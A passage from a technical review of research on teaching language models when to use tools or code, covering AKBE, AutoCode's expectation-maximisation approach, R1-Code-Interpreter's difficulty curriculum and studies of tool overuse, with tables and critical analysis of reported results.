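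*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed labels with labels remade throughout reinforcement learning (RL). In its method, AKBE, the model attempts each training question both with and without a search tool. If any attempt without the tool succeeds, the model learns to imitate one of the successful tool-free attempts. If only attempts with the tool succeed, it learns to imitate the successful attempt with the fewest calls. If every attempt fails, the question provides no example to imitate. The model learns from these examples alongside ordinary RL, which was GRPO in the main tests.

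For comparison, the researchers made the same kind of labels once, from a model that had finished RL, and used them unchanged. The table gives results on questions that require several linked facts.

| Training | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Calls | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 45.4% | 3.16 | 43.2% | 3.77 |
| RL with fixed labels | 45.8% | 2.45 | 44.2% | 2.68 |
| RL with remade labels | 46.8% | 2.60 | 45.2% | 2.94 |

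Remaking the labels raised accuracy by another point in both models, with slightly more calls. But fixed labels still gave higher accuracy and fewer calls than RL alone. It is plausible that they lost only part of their value because the model's abilities changed slowly. Between the early and late stages of AKBE training, the share of questions that Qwen2.5-7B failed both with and without search fell by 5.8 points, and the share it could solve either way rose by 4.2 points.

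Chen and colleagues argue that static datasets such as SMART's cannot follow these changes, but they did not train on SMART's data. Their fixed labels came from a model at the end of training, so early on the labels overstated the learner's abilities and discouraged calls it still needed. Developers normally make labels before training, which would produce the opposite error by encouraging calls that the improved model no longer needs. That would probably lead to more needless calls rather than more wrong answers, but this experiment doesn't measure it.

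Further training can also change how readily a model calls a tool, regardless of what it knows. When trained with RL alone, Qwen3-4B came to use more searches on questions it had answered correctly with two or fewer searches near the start of training. Restraint learned through SFT could wear away in the same way. TATA did continue training after SFT, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), and found almost no change in accuracy or the number of code runs. However, its preference pairs were built from the same scores as the SFT data, so the second stage put little pressure on the models to change their choices.

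Remaking labels requires extra attempts at every question, but this need not slow training. AKBE's training steps were 15% faster on average than those of RL alone, because attempts without search finish quickly and the model gradually made fewer calls. Other methods, such as AutoCode for mathematics, use no labels and instead train the model through RL to decide when to use a tool.

### Beyond mathematics

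TATA's results cover only mathematics, so they don't show whether a model that has learned to prefer code for Olympiad problems would also choose well on logic puzzles or questions about dates. Xu, Wang and colleagues' method worked for trivia as well as arithmetic, but each test used the same kind of question and the same tool as the training. Their results show that developers can repeat the labelling process in a new domain, but they don't show whether a model trained in one domain would choose well in another.

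SMART provides the best evidence of transfer among the three, from two benchmarks that were not in its training data. On GSM8K, the trained Llama 3.1 8B made 0.76 calls per question instead of 2.53, with accuracy almost unchanged at 83.4%. On MINTQA, a set of questions that combine old and recent facts, its calls fell from 4.03 to 1.06 and its accuracy rose from 16.5% to 29.9%. Mistral 7B showed similar changes. Both benchmarks test familiar kinds of material, however, since the training data included mathematics and changing facts. The trained Llama could still make fewer calls on GSM8K, because the original model scored 82.3% with none.

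*ToolVision* (2026) extends the idea to images by training a model to use visual tools. Its training examples come mainly from questions the base model fails, along with a smaller set of short direct answers, which SMART-ER lacks. A stronger model proposes the tool calls, and a committee of eight models, some about the size of the one being trained, judges whether each step helped. The fine-tuned model is then trained further with RL, which seems prudent because another 2026 experiment found that fine-tuning on labels of whether a tool was needed did not reliably reduce tool calls.

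## Reinforcement learning of when to write code

Supervised fine-tuning relies on choices between text and code that somebody made before training began. In reinforcement learning (RL), the reward reflects what the model can do at the time, which ought to make RL well suited to teaching this choice. But if the model never writes code for a question, it can't discover that code would have worked, and if all its attempts fail, RL has no success to reinforce.

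Two research groups ran into these problems in 2025 and responded by changing what the model trains on. AutoCode has the model try both text and code on its training questions. R1-Code-Interpreter starts with questions that the model gets right about half the time and adds the others later.

### ReTool and ToRL

ReTool and ToRL, two systems from 2025, used RL to train models to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) describes ReTool's training as fine-tuning on 2,000 solutions that mix reasoning with code, followed by RL. The reward depends only on the final answer, and is 1 if the answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong.

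This recipe works well on mathematics. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen2.5-7B in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*. The average of the model's scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME) rose from 28.2% to 33.1% after fine-tuning and to 44.7% after RL.

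A higher score after RL doesn't show that the model has learned to choose between text and code. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports that RL raised accuracy on Countdown, a number puzzle similar to Game 24, and increased the average number of working tool calls from below one to about one per attempt. A short search program can solve such puzzles, so calling the tool every time is close to the best policy. RL only had to strengthen the habit of calling the tool, and outcome-only rewards can also strengthen that habit where the tool isn't needed.

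### AutoCode and the hidden choice

In *To Code or not to Code?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) treat the choice between text and code as a hidden variable. A mathematics dataset contains questions and correct answers, but it doesn't record whether a given model should use text or code. Their system, AutoCode, infers the choice with expectation-maximisation (EM), a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating a hidden quantity and updating a model to fit the estimate.

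Two numbers describe each method on a given question:

- π(code) is the chance that the model chooses code when nobody tells it what to use.
- *Q*(code) is the chance that it answers correctly when it does use code.

With π(text) and *Q*(text) defined in the same way, the model's overall chance of a correct answer is:

*P*(right) = π(text) × *Q*(text) + π(code) × *Q*(code)

Training can raise this by improving the choice, which changes π, or by improving the solutions, which changes *Q*. EM works on both through a target split between the methods, called the reference strategy and written *s*. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so any split gives a lower bound:

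log *P*(right) ≥ *s*(text) × log[π(text) × *Q*(text) ÷ *s*(text)] + *s*(code) × log[π(code) × *Q*(code) ÷ *s*(code)]

EM then repeats two steps:

1. In the expectation step, the model stays fixed and *s* changes to make the bound as high as possible. The best value for each method is π × *Q* ÷ *P*(right), which is the share of the model's correct answers that come from that method.
2. In the maximisation step, *s* stays fixed and the model changes. It learns to choose text and code in the proportions *s* gives, and to solve more questions with each.

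After the first step the bound equals log *P*(right), so raising it in the second must raise *P*(right) as well. That guarantee holds only if both steps are exact, and AutoCode approximates them. It replaces the exact split with an exponential formula:

*s*(method) is proportional to exp(α × π(method) × *Q*(method))

The number α controls how sharply the split favours the method with the larger product.

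Wang and colleagues estimate π and *Q* by sampling eight attempts, or rollouts, per question. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Autonomous Code Integration for Math Language Models* (2025), used five. In some attempts the model chooses its own method, and in others the prompt tells it which to use. Plain RL lacks the prompted attempts, which measure how well code works on a question even if the model would almost never choose it.

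### When the formula favours the worse method

Suppose a model chooses code for a question 20% of the time and text 80% of the time. Code succeeds in 75% of attempts and text in 25%. The products are:

- code: 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15
- text: 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20

Text has the larger product, so the formula favours it even though code is three times as likely to succeed. How much this matters depends on α.

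| Rule | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model's current choice | 80% | 20% |
| Exact EM split | 57% | 43% |
| Exponential formula, α = 1 | 51% | 49% |
| Exponential formula, α = 10 | 62% | 38% |
| Exponential formula, α = 50 | 92% | 8% |
| Exponential formula, α = infinity | 100% | 0% |

The exact split still gives text the larger share, but it moves the model towards code. If the success rates stayed the same and the model matched the split each time, its use of code would rise from 20% to 43%, then 69%, then 87%. The exponential formula also moves the model towards code if α is small.

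With α set to infinity, as Wang and colleagues had it in the first version, the model practises only the method with the larger product, which here is text. If it learned to always choose text, it would answer correctly 25% of the time, down from 35% before training, unless its text solutions improved. It would also choose code less often in the next round, making the product for code even smaller. In this example, the model would practise code under that setting only if it already chose code more than a quarter of the time.

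AutoCode can therefore find that code works better and then ignore that result because the model rarely uses code. Weighting by π does keep the model from changing its habits on weak evidence. Even with eight attempts by the same method, a measured success rate of 75% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The model also learns from many questions at once, so similar questions on which code works better could outweigh this one. But a rule meant to match the method to the model's abilities would give more weight to *Q* and less to π.

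The model's existing habit also determines which method the formula favours when both always succeed. If the model uses code for such a question 70% of the time, the formula favours code, even though every call is unnecessary. Wang and colleagues say AutoCode runs code less often because the choices it imitates use as little code as possible. That description fits the ideal strategy they use to evaluate the trained model, which chooses text when both methods do equally well, but the formula doesn't penalise code calls.

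### Learning from stored attempts

AutoCode builds its training examples from the sampled attempts. Some begin with a phrase that indicates the method, such as "Let's write a program", followed by a solution. Others join a failed attempt by one method to a successful attempt by the other, so that the model is also trained to switch methods.

A single training update then makes the announced method more probable, as supervised fine-tuning would, and makes the solution more or less probable according to its reward. The update is off-policy, meaning the model learns from stored attempts that an earlier version of it wrote, or that it wrote under different instructions.

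To correct for this mismatch, the update multiplies the reward for each solution by the ratio of the current model's probability of producing it to the model's probability when the attempt was sampled. Wang and colleagues keep this ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, which stops a few stored attempts from dominating the update. For example, if the current model is 1.5 times as likely to produce a solution as before, that solution gets a weight of 1.2.

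### AutoCode against standard RL

Wang and colleagues report that AutoCode raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 60.4% to 71.4% on MATH500 and from 13.2% to 22.6% on AIME 2024. The AIME gain is less certain because the two AIME 2024 exams have only 30 questions in total, so 9.4 points is about three questions.

The first version gives a detailed comparison with standard RL on two older mathematics models of about seven billion parameters.

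| Model and training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K code use | MATH accuracy | MATH code use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath, told to use code | 84.5% | 100% | 56.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeekMath, standard RL | 82.9% | 0.3% | 56.7% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeekMath, AutoCode | 89.4% | 6.8% | 65.3% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2-Math, told to use code | 84.7% | 100% | 52.4% | 100% |
| Qwen2-Math, standard RL | 86.3% | 69.6% | 61.3% | 64.7% |
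| Qwen2-Math, AutoCode | 87.4% | 24.4% | 64.6% | 48.9% |

AutoCode was more accurate in all four comparisons, by 1.1 to 8.5 points. It used less code than standard RL with Qwen2-Math but slightly more with DeepSeekMath. The paper's headline reduction in code use of up to 65% compares AutoCode with a model that runs code on every question, which is an easy baseline to beat.

After standard RL, DeepSeekMath almost stopped using code on GSM8K, while Qwen2-Math came to use it on most questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that RL picked up a statistical tendency in Qwen2-Math, which was more accurate overall with code. If so, the model learned to favor code across the whole dataset rather than to choose for each question.

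These results don't show that RL in general needs EM. To keep the computation comparable, the standard RL baseline also learned off-policy from stored attempts, whereas ReTool's model kept generating new attempts as it trained. The results table lists standard RL after two rounds of training but doesn't give the number of rounds for the full method, so extra training might explain some of the gap. In the training curves, however, standard RL levelled off early while AutoCode continued to improve. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why EM did better.

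Training on examples that switch from a failed method to a successful one also seems to help. Without them, DeepSeekMath scored 57.9% on MATH instead of 65.3%. But the 57.9% comes from the first round of training, so the real difference is probably smaller.

### R1-Code-Interpreter and the problem of many tasks

AutoCode, ReTool and ToRL were trained and tested on mathematics. Chen and colleagues wanted R1-Code-Interpreter to use code across many kinds of problems, so they collected 144 tasks in logic, planning, spatial reasoning, search and mathematics. Of these, 33 came from SymBench, the benchmark built for CodeSteer. They trained the model on 107 tasks and kept the other 37 for testing.

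Training began with supervised fine-tuning on about 6,500 solutions written by GPT-4o, all with correct final answers. The prompts mixed free choice and forced switching, as for CodeSteer. RL with GRPO followed. The model made five attempts per question and could run up to eight programs per attempt, each for up to 60 seconds.

The reward for an attempt has three terms:

- +1.0 for a correct final answer
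- +0.1 if every response has the right format, and −0.1 otherwise
- −0.1 if the attempt takes more than six turns

A correct answer in the right format earns a reward of 1.1 whether the model worked it out in text or ran five programs. If the attempt takes seven turns, it earns 1.0. The reward therefore depends almost entirely on the outcome and gives the model little reason to make fewer tool calls.

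Plain GRPO improved the models only slightly. Chen and colleagues varied the number of training tasks, using 50 questions from each, and the largest gain in average score fell from 27.4 points with one task to 3.3 points with all 107. On many tasks the model scored below 10%, and often zero, so its attempts rarely earned a reward for a correct answer.

### Why half-solved questions teach the most

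GRPO provides no training signal about correctness on a question when the model's attempts are all right or all wrong. Chen and colleagues base a mathematical argument on this, using *p*, the model's chance of answering a question correctly.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model makes *G* attempts. The expected squared distance of a reward from the group average is:

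*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 − 1/*G*)

Each attempt pushes the model's parameters in some direction, with a strength set by the attempt's distance from the group average. The expected squared size of the combined push can't exceed this quantity times the average squared size of the individual directions. The quantity is largest at *p* = 0.5 and approaches zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1.

With five attempts, the values are as follows. The last column is the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers.

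| Chance of a right answer | *p*(1 − *p*) | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 23% |
| 20% | 0.16 | 67% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 94% |
| 80% | 0.16 | 67% |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 23% |

The value at *p* = 0.5 is 5.3 times the value at *p* = 0.05. At *p* = 0.05, more than three-quarters of groups contain no right answer, so most of the attempts don't help the model learn. GRPO also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. When questions are too hard or too easy, this penalty dominates the update and pulls the model back towards where it started, so more training steps don't solve the problem.

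The proof uses a simplified GRPO that subtracts the group average from each reward but omits the usual division by the standard deviation. With that division, every mixed group has the same total weight, so the signal depends on how often mixed groups occur. At *p* = 0.5, 94% of groups are mixed, compared with 23% at *p* = 0.05, so the signal is still about four times as strong at *p* = 0.5. The argument therefore still holds, although the signal no longer scales exactly with *p*(1 − *p*).

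### A curriculum in four stages

Chen and colleagues use this result to decide which questions the model should practise first. After fine-tuning, they have it answer each training question 20 times, five times under each of four approaches:

- text only
- code only
- a free choice between text and code
- a CodeSteer-style loop in which a second copy of the model gives guidance

The share of correct answers estimates *p*. The question's improvement potential is 4*p*(1 − *p*), which ranges from 0 to 1. Ten right answers out of 20 give a potential of 1, while one right answer gives 0.19.

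They then sort the questions into four groups of equal size. The cut-offs correspond roughly to these numbers of right answers:

| Stage | Potential of the questions added | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 to 1.00 | 4 to 16 |
| 2 | 0.48 to 0.64 | 3 or 17 |
| 3 | 0.32 to 0.48 | 2 or 18 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.32 | 0, 1, 19 or 20 |

Each stage lasts 150 steps and keeps the questions from earlier stages. The curriculum leaves both the easiest and the hardest questions until last, whereas an ordinary one moves from easy to hard. By then the model may have improved enough to solve some of the hard questions occasionally, which gives GRPO both correct and incorrect answers to the same question to compare. Most of the improvement came in the first two stages, and the fourth added little.

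Mixing four approaches also helps identify questions on which the choice between text and code matters. Suppose text fails all five times, code succeeds all five times, and the two mixed approaches succeed in five of their ten combined attempts. The question then has 10 right answers out of 20, which gives it the highest possible potential.

The estimate can mislead for the same reason. During GRPO the model always chooses freely between text and code. If it would choose text every time on that question, all its attempts would fail and it would learn nothing from them, whatever the potential score. AutoCode instead adds attempts in which the model is prompted to use code.

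The estimates of potential, like fixed training labels, go out of date as the model improves. Chen and colleagues tested this by re-estimating potential before each stage. The model learned faster but reached about the same final performance, and the extra sampling used more compute. With AKBE, however, remaking the labels raised accuracy slightly.

### What fine-tuning and RL each added

The table shows average accuracy on the 37 test tasks for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

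| Training and method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, text only | 18.3% | 32.2% | 44.1% |
| None, code only | 21.8% | 41.5% | 47.0% |
| None, free choice | 20.1% | 38.1% | 44.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 48.0% | 57.0% | 60.1% |
| Fine-tuning and plain GRPO | 51.5% | 60.6% | 63.6% |
| Fine-tuning and GRPO, ordered by difficulty | 53.4% | 62.7% | 66.4% |
| Fine-tuning and GRPO, ordered by potential | 58.0% | 66.6% | 72.4% |

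In the paper's main result, the curriculum raised the average gain from RL from 3.4 to 9.3 points across the training and test tasks for all three models. On the test tasks alone, the gain rose from 3.5 to 10.6 points. Ordering questions by potential also beat ordering them by difficulty at every model size, so the benefit didn't come only from dividing the training into stages.

Fine-tuning still improved the model more than RL did. The 14B model rose from 44.1% to 72.4%, with fine-tuning adding 16.0 points, plain GRPO 3.5 and the curriculum another 8.8. When Chen and colleagues skipped fine-tuning, RL barely improved the model, even with the curriculum.

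The 14B model narrowly beat GPT-4o with OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which scored 70.9%. GPT-4o had also written the examples used to fine-tune the 14B model. But the comparison favours the trained model, because the test tasks come from the same three collections as the training tasks. It is also weak evidence about current models.

Tests on less familiar material support the method better. On GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the 14B model scored 40.1% when reasoning in text before training and 50.2% afterwards. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, it rose from 30.0% to 42.0%. Chen and colleagues also trained a 14B model without BIG-Bench Hard, one of the three task collections, and it did about as well on those tasks as the original.

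### Programs that check answers

After RL, the models more often wrote another program to test an answer they had already found. In one example, the 14B model works on a Blocksworld puzzle. Its first program uses a simple search and runs out of time. Its second uses A*, a more efficient search, and finds a sequence of moves. Its third carries out the moves one by one and confirms that they reach the goal.

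Chen and colleagues report that the share of answers with a check rose substantially. GPT-4o judged which programs counted as checks. The reward contains no term for checking, so the habit must have helped the models get answers right, or at least been compatible with doing so. Chen and colleagues didn't test how accurate the models would have been without the checks.

Checks also make it harder to say which calls are needless. If the answer was already correct, the check changed nothing, but that was clear only after it ran. Even with checks, the models solved most problems with fewer than four program runs and within two minutes.

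### Training cost

Running the programs took up much of the training time, and the GPUs sat idle while they waited for results. Chen and colleagues moved this work to five separate machines with 64 processor cores each, which ran many programs in parallel.

The paper's introduction says the change cut training from about 4,500 GPU hours to 1,845, which is a 59% saving, but the same sentence and later passages give the saving as 39%. A 39% saving from 4,500 hours would leave about 2,745. If 1,845 is the correct final figure, a 39% saving implies a starting point of about 3,025.

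The figure of 1,845 GPU hours is probably the most reliable of the three, because Chen and colleagues repeat it when they discuss the compute used to train the 14B model. On their 16 H100 chips, that is nearly five days of training.

### Habits that help, and for which models

Work from 2026 looks more closely at what good users of code do. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues looked for four habits in the answers of three models on SymBench:

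- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that has failed
- setting subgoals
- backward chaining, or working back from the desired result

Qwen3-8B, the most accurate model at 66.5%, showed every habit more often than the other two. Backtracking appeared in 44% of its answers, compared with 9% for Qwen2.5-7B (36.2% accuracy) and 7% for Llama 3.1 8B (10.3% accuracy). Subgoals were common in all three, so they are less useful for distinguishing strong models from weak ones. With only three models that differ in many other ways, we can't conclude from these figures that the habits caused the higher scores.

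To test this more directly, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the fine-tuning solutions to display the four habits, then trained each model in ReTool's two stages. The table gives average scores on MATH500 and the two AIME exams.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with habits | RL | RL with habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 33.9% | 36.8% | 51.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.1% | 35.2% | 44.7% | 49.5% |
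| Qwen3-8B | 52.1% | 45.1% | 74.0% | 65.6% |

The habits helped both Qwen2.5 models and harmed Qwen3-8B. The gains of 6.3% and 10.7% in the paper's text are relative increases for Qwen2.5-7B, equal to 2.1 and 4.8 points. Qwen3-8B displayed the habits after training, so it had learned them. But its answers became much shorter after fine-tuning, and after RL it used fewer words such as "wait" and "check" than the version trained without the added habits. The researchers suspect that both changes contributed to the harm, though they haven't isolated either as the cause.

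A further test suggests that Qwen3-8B's earlier training mattered. When the researchers fine-tuned the base version, which hadn't yet been trained as a reasoning model, the habits raised the average by about 7% in relative terms. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) similarly warns that adding tools to a strong reasoning model isn't straightforward, because training has to change behaviour that is already largely fixed. Examples that improve a weak model's reasoning may replace better reasoning in a strong one.

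Prompting the habits with single words had smaller and less predictable effects. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues made models continue reasoning by adding a word where they would have stopped. Adding "let" twice raised Qwen3-8B's score on optimisation tasks from 20.0% to 23.2%, but lowered its score on search tasks from 58.4% to 57.0%. Adding "wait" didn't improve its score in any of the six categories. Each of the three words the researchers tried lowered most of the smaller Qwen3-4B's scores.

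### Better choices or better programs

Most of these gains could come from solving problems better with code, without any improvement in deciding when to use it. The clearest evidence comes from the smallest R1-Code-Interpreter model, which solved 18.3% of the test questions in text and 21.8% in code before training. Even if it had always chosen the better of its two answers, it could have solved at most 40.1%. After fine-tuning and RL, it solved 58.0%. At least 17.9 points must therefore have come from solving problems better, including by trying several programs and learning from their output.

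AutoCode shows a similar pattern on OlympiadBench, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Before AutoCode training, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for mathematics solved 7.0% of the problems in text and 6.8% in code. After training, it solved 13.2%. Better choices between text and code could explain this gain on their own only if the choices were almost perfect and the two methods solved almost entirely different problems, which is unlikely.

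Wang and colleagues also compared AutoCode's choices with an ideal strategy that uses code only when text would fail. AutoCode matched the ideal more often than standard RL did, which is evidence of better routing. Yet a significant share of its correct answers came from the method the ideal strategy would not have chosen. Wang and colleagues suggest that training made the model better at solving problems with the less promising method.

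Some later systems train code writing separately. *THOR* applies RL both to the whole solution and to the individual steps where the model writes code, because a successful tool call partway through strongly predicts a correct final answer. *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that success in long attempts may also depend on the reasoning before a call, the wording of the request, and how the model interprets and uses the result. An outcome-only reward combines all of these and the decision to call into a single score.

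In an example from Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 first answers a question wrongly in text. When told to use code, it writes a program that produces the correct answer, but then gives its own wrong answer instead.

Researchers could separate the two kinds of improvement by testing a trained model three times on the same questions: once restricted to text, once required to use code, and once free to choose. Higher scores in the two restricted tests would show that the model had become better at solving problems. Free choices that came closer to the better of the two restricted answers on each question would show better routing. The main results for R1-Code-Interpreter and in the first AutoCode paper give only the free-choice score after training.

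## Why models call tools they do not need, and preference training against it

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) measured how often models call tools they don't need. They proposed that models do this because they misjudge what they can do unaided, and because RL that rewards only the final answer doesn't penalise unnecessary calls. To address the first cause, they tested preference training that favours answers with few calls. For the second, they tested a reward that deducts points for calls.

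An unneeded tool call can be redundant or irrelevant. A call is redundant if the model could have done the work itself, such as when it uses Python to add two small numbers. A call is irrelevant if the tool can't help, such as when the model uses a calculator for a question about the weather.

### Simple and complex questions

The main experiment used 16 models and the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems:

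1. Each model answered every question eight times in text.
2. The researchers labelled a question "simple" for that model if at least half of its answers were right, and "complex" otherwise.
3. The model answered eight more times with a Python interpreter, which it could use or ignore.

The table gives average accuracy and the number of calls per question. The RL-trained group consists of ReTool and similar models.

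| Models | Simple: text | Simple: tool | Calls | Complex: text | Complex: tool | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3% | 95.0% | 0.10 | 11.2% | 17.0% | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 | 98.0% | 86.5% | 0.86 | 11.9% | 62.9% | 0.88 |
| Six frontier models | 93.2% | 86.4% | 0.53 | 16.4% | 46.0% | 0.58 |
| Four RL-trained models | 93.2% | 89.9% | 1.42 | 18.3% | 29.1% | 1.57 |
| Six open models | 95.8% | 81.3% | 0.86 | 14.1% | 15.6% | 0.93 |

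On average, models in all three groups called the tool almost as often on simple questions as on complex ones. Access to the tool raised accuracy on complex questions and lowered it on simple ones. The large loss among the open models on simple questions came mostly from two Llama models, which lost 28 and 49 points, while the other four lost an average of 2.5.

Some models do call tools more often on harder questions, even if they hardly distinguish between questions within GSM8K. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.10 calls per question on simple GSM8K questions and 1.33 on simple questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competition exams. Gemini 3's average rose from 0.86 to 1.92.

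Zeng and colleagues measured irrelevant calls with a standard test in which none of the available tools suits the request. On average, the best models correctly made no call 80.2% of the time, and open models 62.5%.

### How much of the drop comes from sorting

The paper appears to use the same eight answers to sort the questions and to measure unaided accuracy, since it doesn't describe separate runs for the two. This would exaggerate the drop on simple questions and the gain on complex ones.

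Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question in a set correctly, and it tries each one eight times. By chance, it will get at least four answers right on 64% of the questions, which are then labeled "simple", and it will average 61% on them. It will average 31% on the rest, which are labeled "complex". If the model then answers every question again with a tool that makes no difference, it will average 50% in both groups. The tool will seem to have lowered accuracy by 11 points on the "simple" questions and raised it by 19 on the "complex" ones.

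Combining the two groups removes this effect, because every question then counts regardless of its label. The combined scores below weight each group by its number of questions.

| Model | Text | With tool | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.3% | 91.5% | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3 | 85.2% | 83.0% | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.3% | 91.8% | −4.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 85.5% | 76.0% | −9.5 |
| GLM-4.6 | 89.2% | 87.2% | −2.1 |
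| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.4% | 69.7% | +33.3 |

Five of the six frontier models did worse overall with the interpreter, so the harm isn't only a result of how the questions were sorted. But the sorting makes the size of the drop on simple questions uncertain. If the text test were repeated, any correct answers lost in the simple group would, on average, be gained in the complex group. GPT-5.2 had only 59 complex questions, so even if its score on them rose from 11% to 50%, its score on the 1,260 simple ones would fall by 1.8 points, less than half of its 4.3-point drop. Gemini 3 had 196 complex questions, and the same assumption would account for 6.6 of its 11.5 points.

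Claude Haiku 4.5's text score is implausible. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, scored 82.3% on GSM8K without tools in the SMART experiments. Errors in extracting Claude's answers would explain the low score better than difficulty with grade-school arithmetic. Gemini 3's 85.2% also looks low compared with the 96.1% that the same calculation gives for the small open model Qwen3-8B. If formatting or extraction errors put questions in the "complex" group, some of the 29.6-point average gain there has little to do with using Python.

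### Losses with hardly any calls

Zeng and colleagues attribute the harm on simple questions to the text that calls add, which could interfere with the model's reasoning. GPT-5.2's results don't fit this well, because it lost 4.3 points while making only one call for every ten answers. The calls could have caused that loss only if more than 40% of them turned a right answer into a wrong one. GLM-4.6 lost 5.0 points with 0.09 calls per question, so more than half of its calls would have had to do the same.

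The instructions for calling tools may do harm even when the model makes no call. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, separated these effects by adding one part of the tool setup at a time. They used GSM8K questions, both in their original form and with distracting text added, and gave the models a calculator. GPT-4.1-mini's average score changed as follows:

- 90.7% when reasoning in text
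- 86.8% with the tool-calling format but no tool
- 48.8% when it could make calls but the tool returned a meaningless placeholder
- 76.6% with a working calculator

The format alone accounted for a loss of 4.0 points, close to GPT-5.2's whole loss. The placeholder probably exaggerates the loss from making calls, since an empty result may confuse a model in a way a real one wouldn't. That would exaggerate the benefit of the working calculator by the same amount. But the overall loss of 14.1 points doesn't depend on the placeholder. Distracting text doesn't fully explain it either, since GPT-4.1-mini fell from 93.2% to 75.4% on the original questions. Even when Zhang and colleagues replaced the calculator's output with the correct final answer, the model scored only 82.2%.

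Some of the loss on simple questions therefore probably comes from the tool setup rather than from decisions to call the tool. In GPT-5.2's AIME results, the model scored 99.8% on 50 simple questions in text and 52.3% with the interpreter. That drop looks more like the result of a faulty setup than of a tendency to call Python unnecessarily.

### Accuracy over 1,024 tries

To test whether models misjudge their own knowledge, Zeng and colleagues had each model answer every GSM8K and AIME question 1,024 times in text, without tools, and used the share of right answers as a measure of what it knew. They also gave each model eight separate attempts per question in which it could use Python. They then grouped the questions by unaided accuracy and compared the number of Python calls in each group.

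This design largely avoids the sorting problem. With 1,024 tries, the standard error of a question's score is at most 1.6 percentage points, so few questions end up in the wrong group by chance. The tool still lowered accuracy on easy questions, and for Qwen3-8B this began with questions the model could already answer about 80% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues found that models did not consistently make fewer tool calls as their unaided accuracy rose, as they should have if they judged their abilities well. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on questions that it almost always answered correctly in text. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call on questions they got right less than 20% of the time. The tool helped most on questions where unaided accuracy was 20% to 40% for Qwen3-8B and 10% to 30% for Gemini 3.

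The researchers call this a "knowledge epistemic illusion", meaning that models misjudge what they know. But they observed the models' behaviour and didn't measure those judgements. A model could judge its knowledge accurately and fail to act on that judgement, as the title of Sun and colleagues' paper, *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, suggests. It could also have learned in training to start every mathematics answer with a program.

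Models also fail to call tools they need. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that on arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B failed to make necessary calls at a rate of 30.1% and Llama 3.2 3B at 39.0%. In both models, this was more common than making unnecessary calls. Qwen3-8B tended to overuse tools on arithmetic but underuse them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A general tendency to underestimate its own knowledge can't explain both patterns.

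### Preferring the answer with fewer calls

Zeng and colleagues' first remedy, knowledge-aware DPO, trains a model to prefer solutions that use few tool calls. They sampled 1,024 attempts at questions from the GSM8K training set and paired attempts at the same question. In each pair, the preferred attempt reached the correct answer with the fewest calls, typically none or one, while the rejected attempt used many.

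Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens and gives away 15 pens, and a model is asked how many are left. In the preferred attempt, the model writes 12 × 8 = 96 and 96 − 15 = 81. In the rejected one, it runs one program to multiply, another to subtract and a third to check the result. If both attempts reach 81, training on the pair teaches the model only to make fewer calls. If the rejected attempt is wrong, training also teaches it to answer correctly, and the two effects are hard to separate afterwards.

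The researchers applied this to Qwen3-8B and to ReTool-32B, one of the RL-trained models. They report that ReTool-32B made 82.8% fewer calls and its accuracy rose by about 3%, while Qwen3-8B made 22.7% fewer calls and its accuracy rose by about 1%. Results on individual benchmarks vary much more.

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calls before | Calls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
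| ReTool-32B, GSM8K | 87.3% | 94.2% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| ReTool-32B, AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 53.3% | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| ReTool-32B, AIME 2025 | 36.7% | 43.3% | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 86.1% | 89.6% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 43.3% | 33.3% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 33.3% | 1.2 | 1.5 |

ReTool-32B improved on all three tests while making fewer tool calls, which is good evidence that many of its original calls were unnecessary. Calls fell most on GSM8K, the source of the training pairs.

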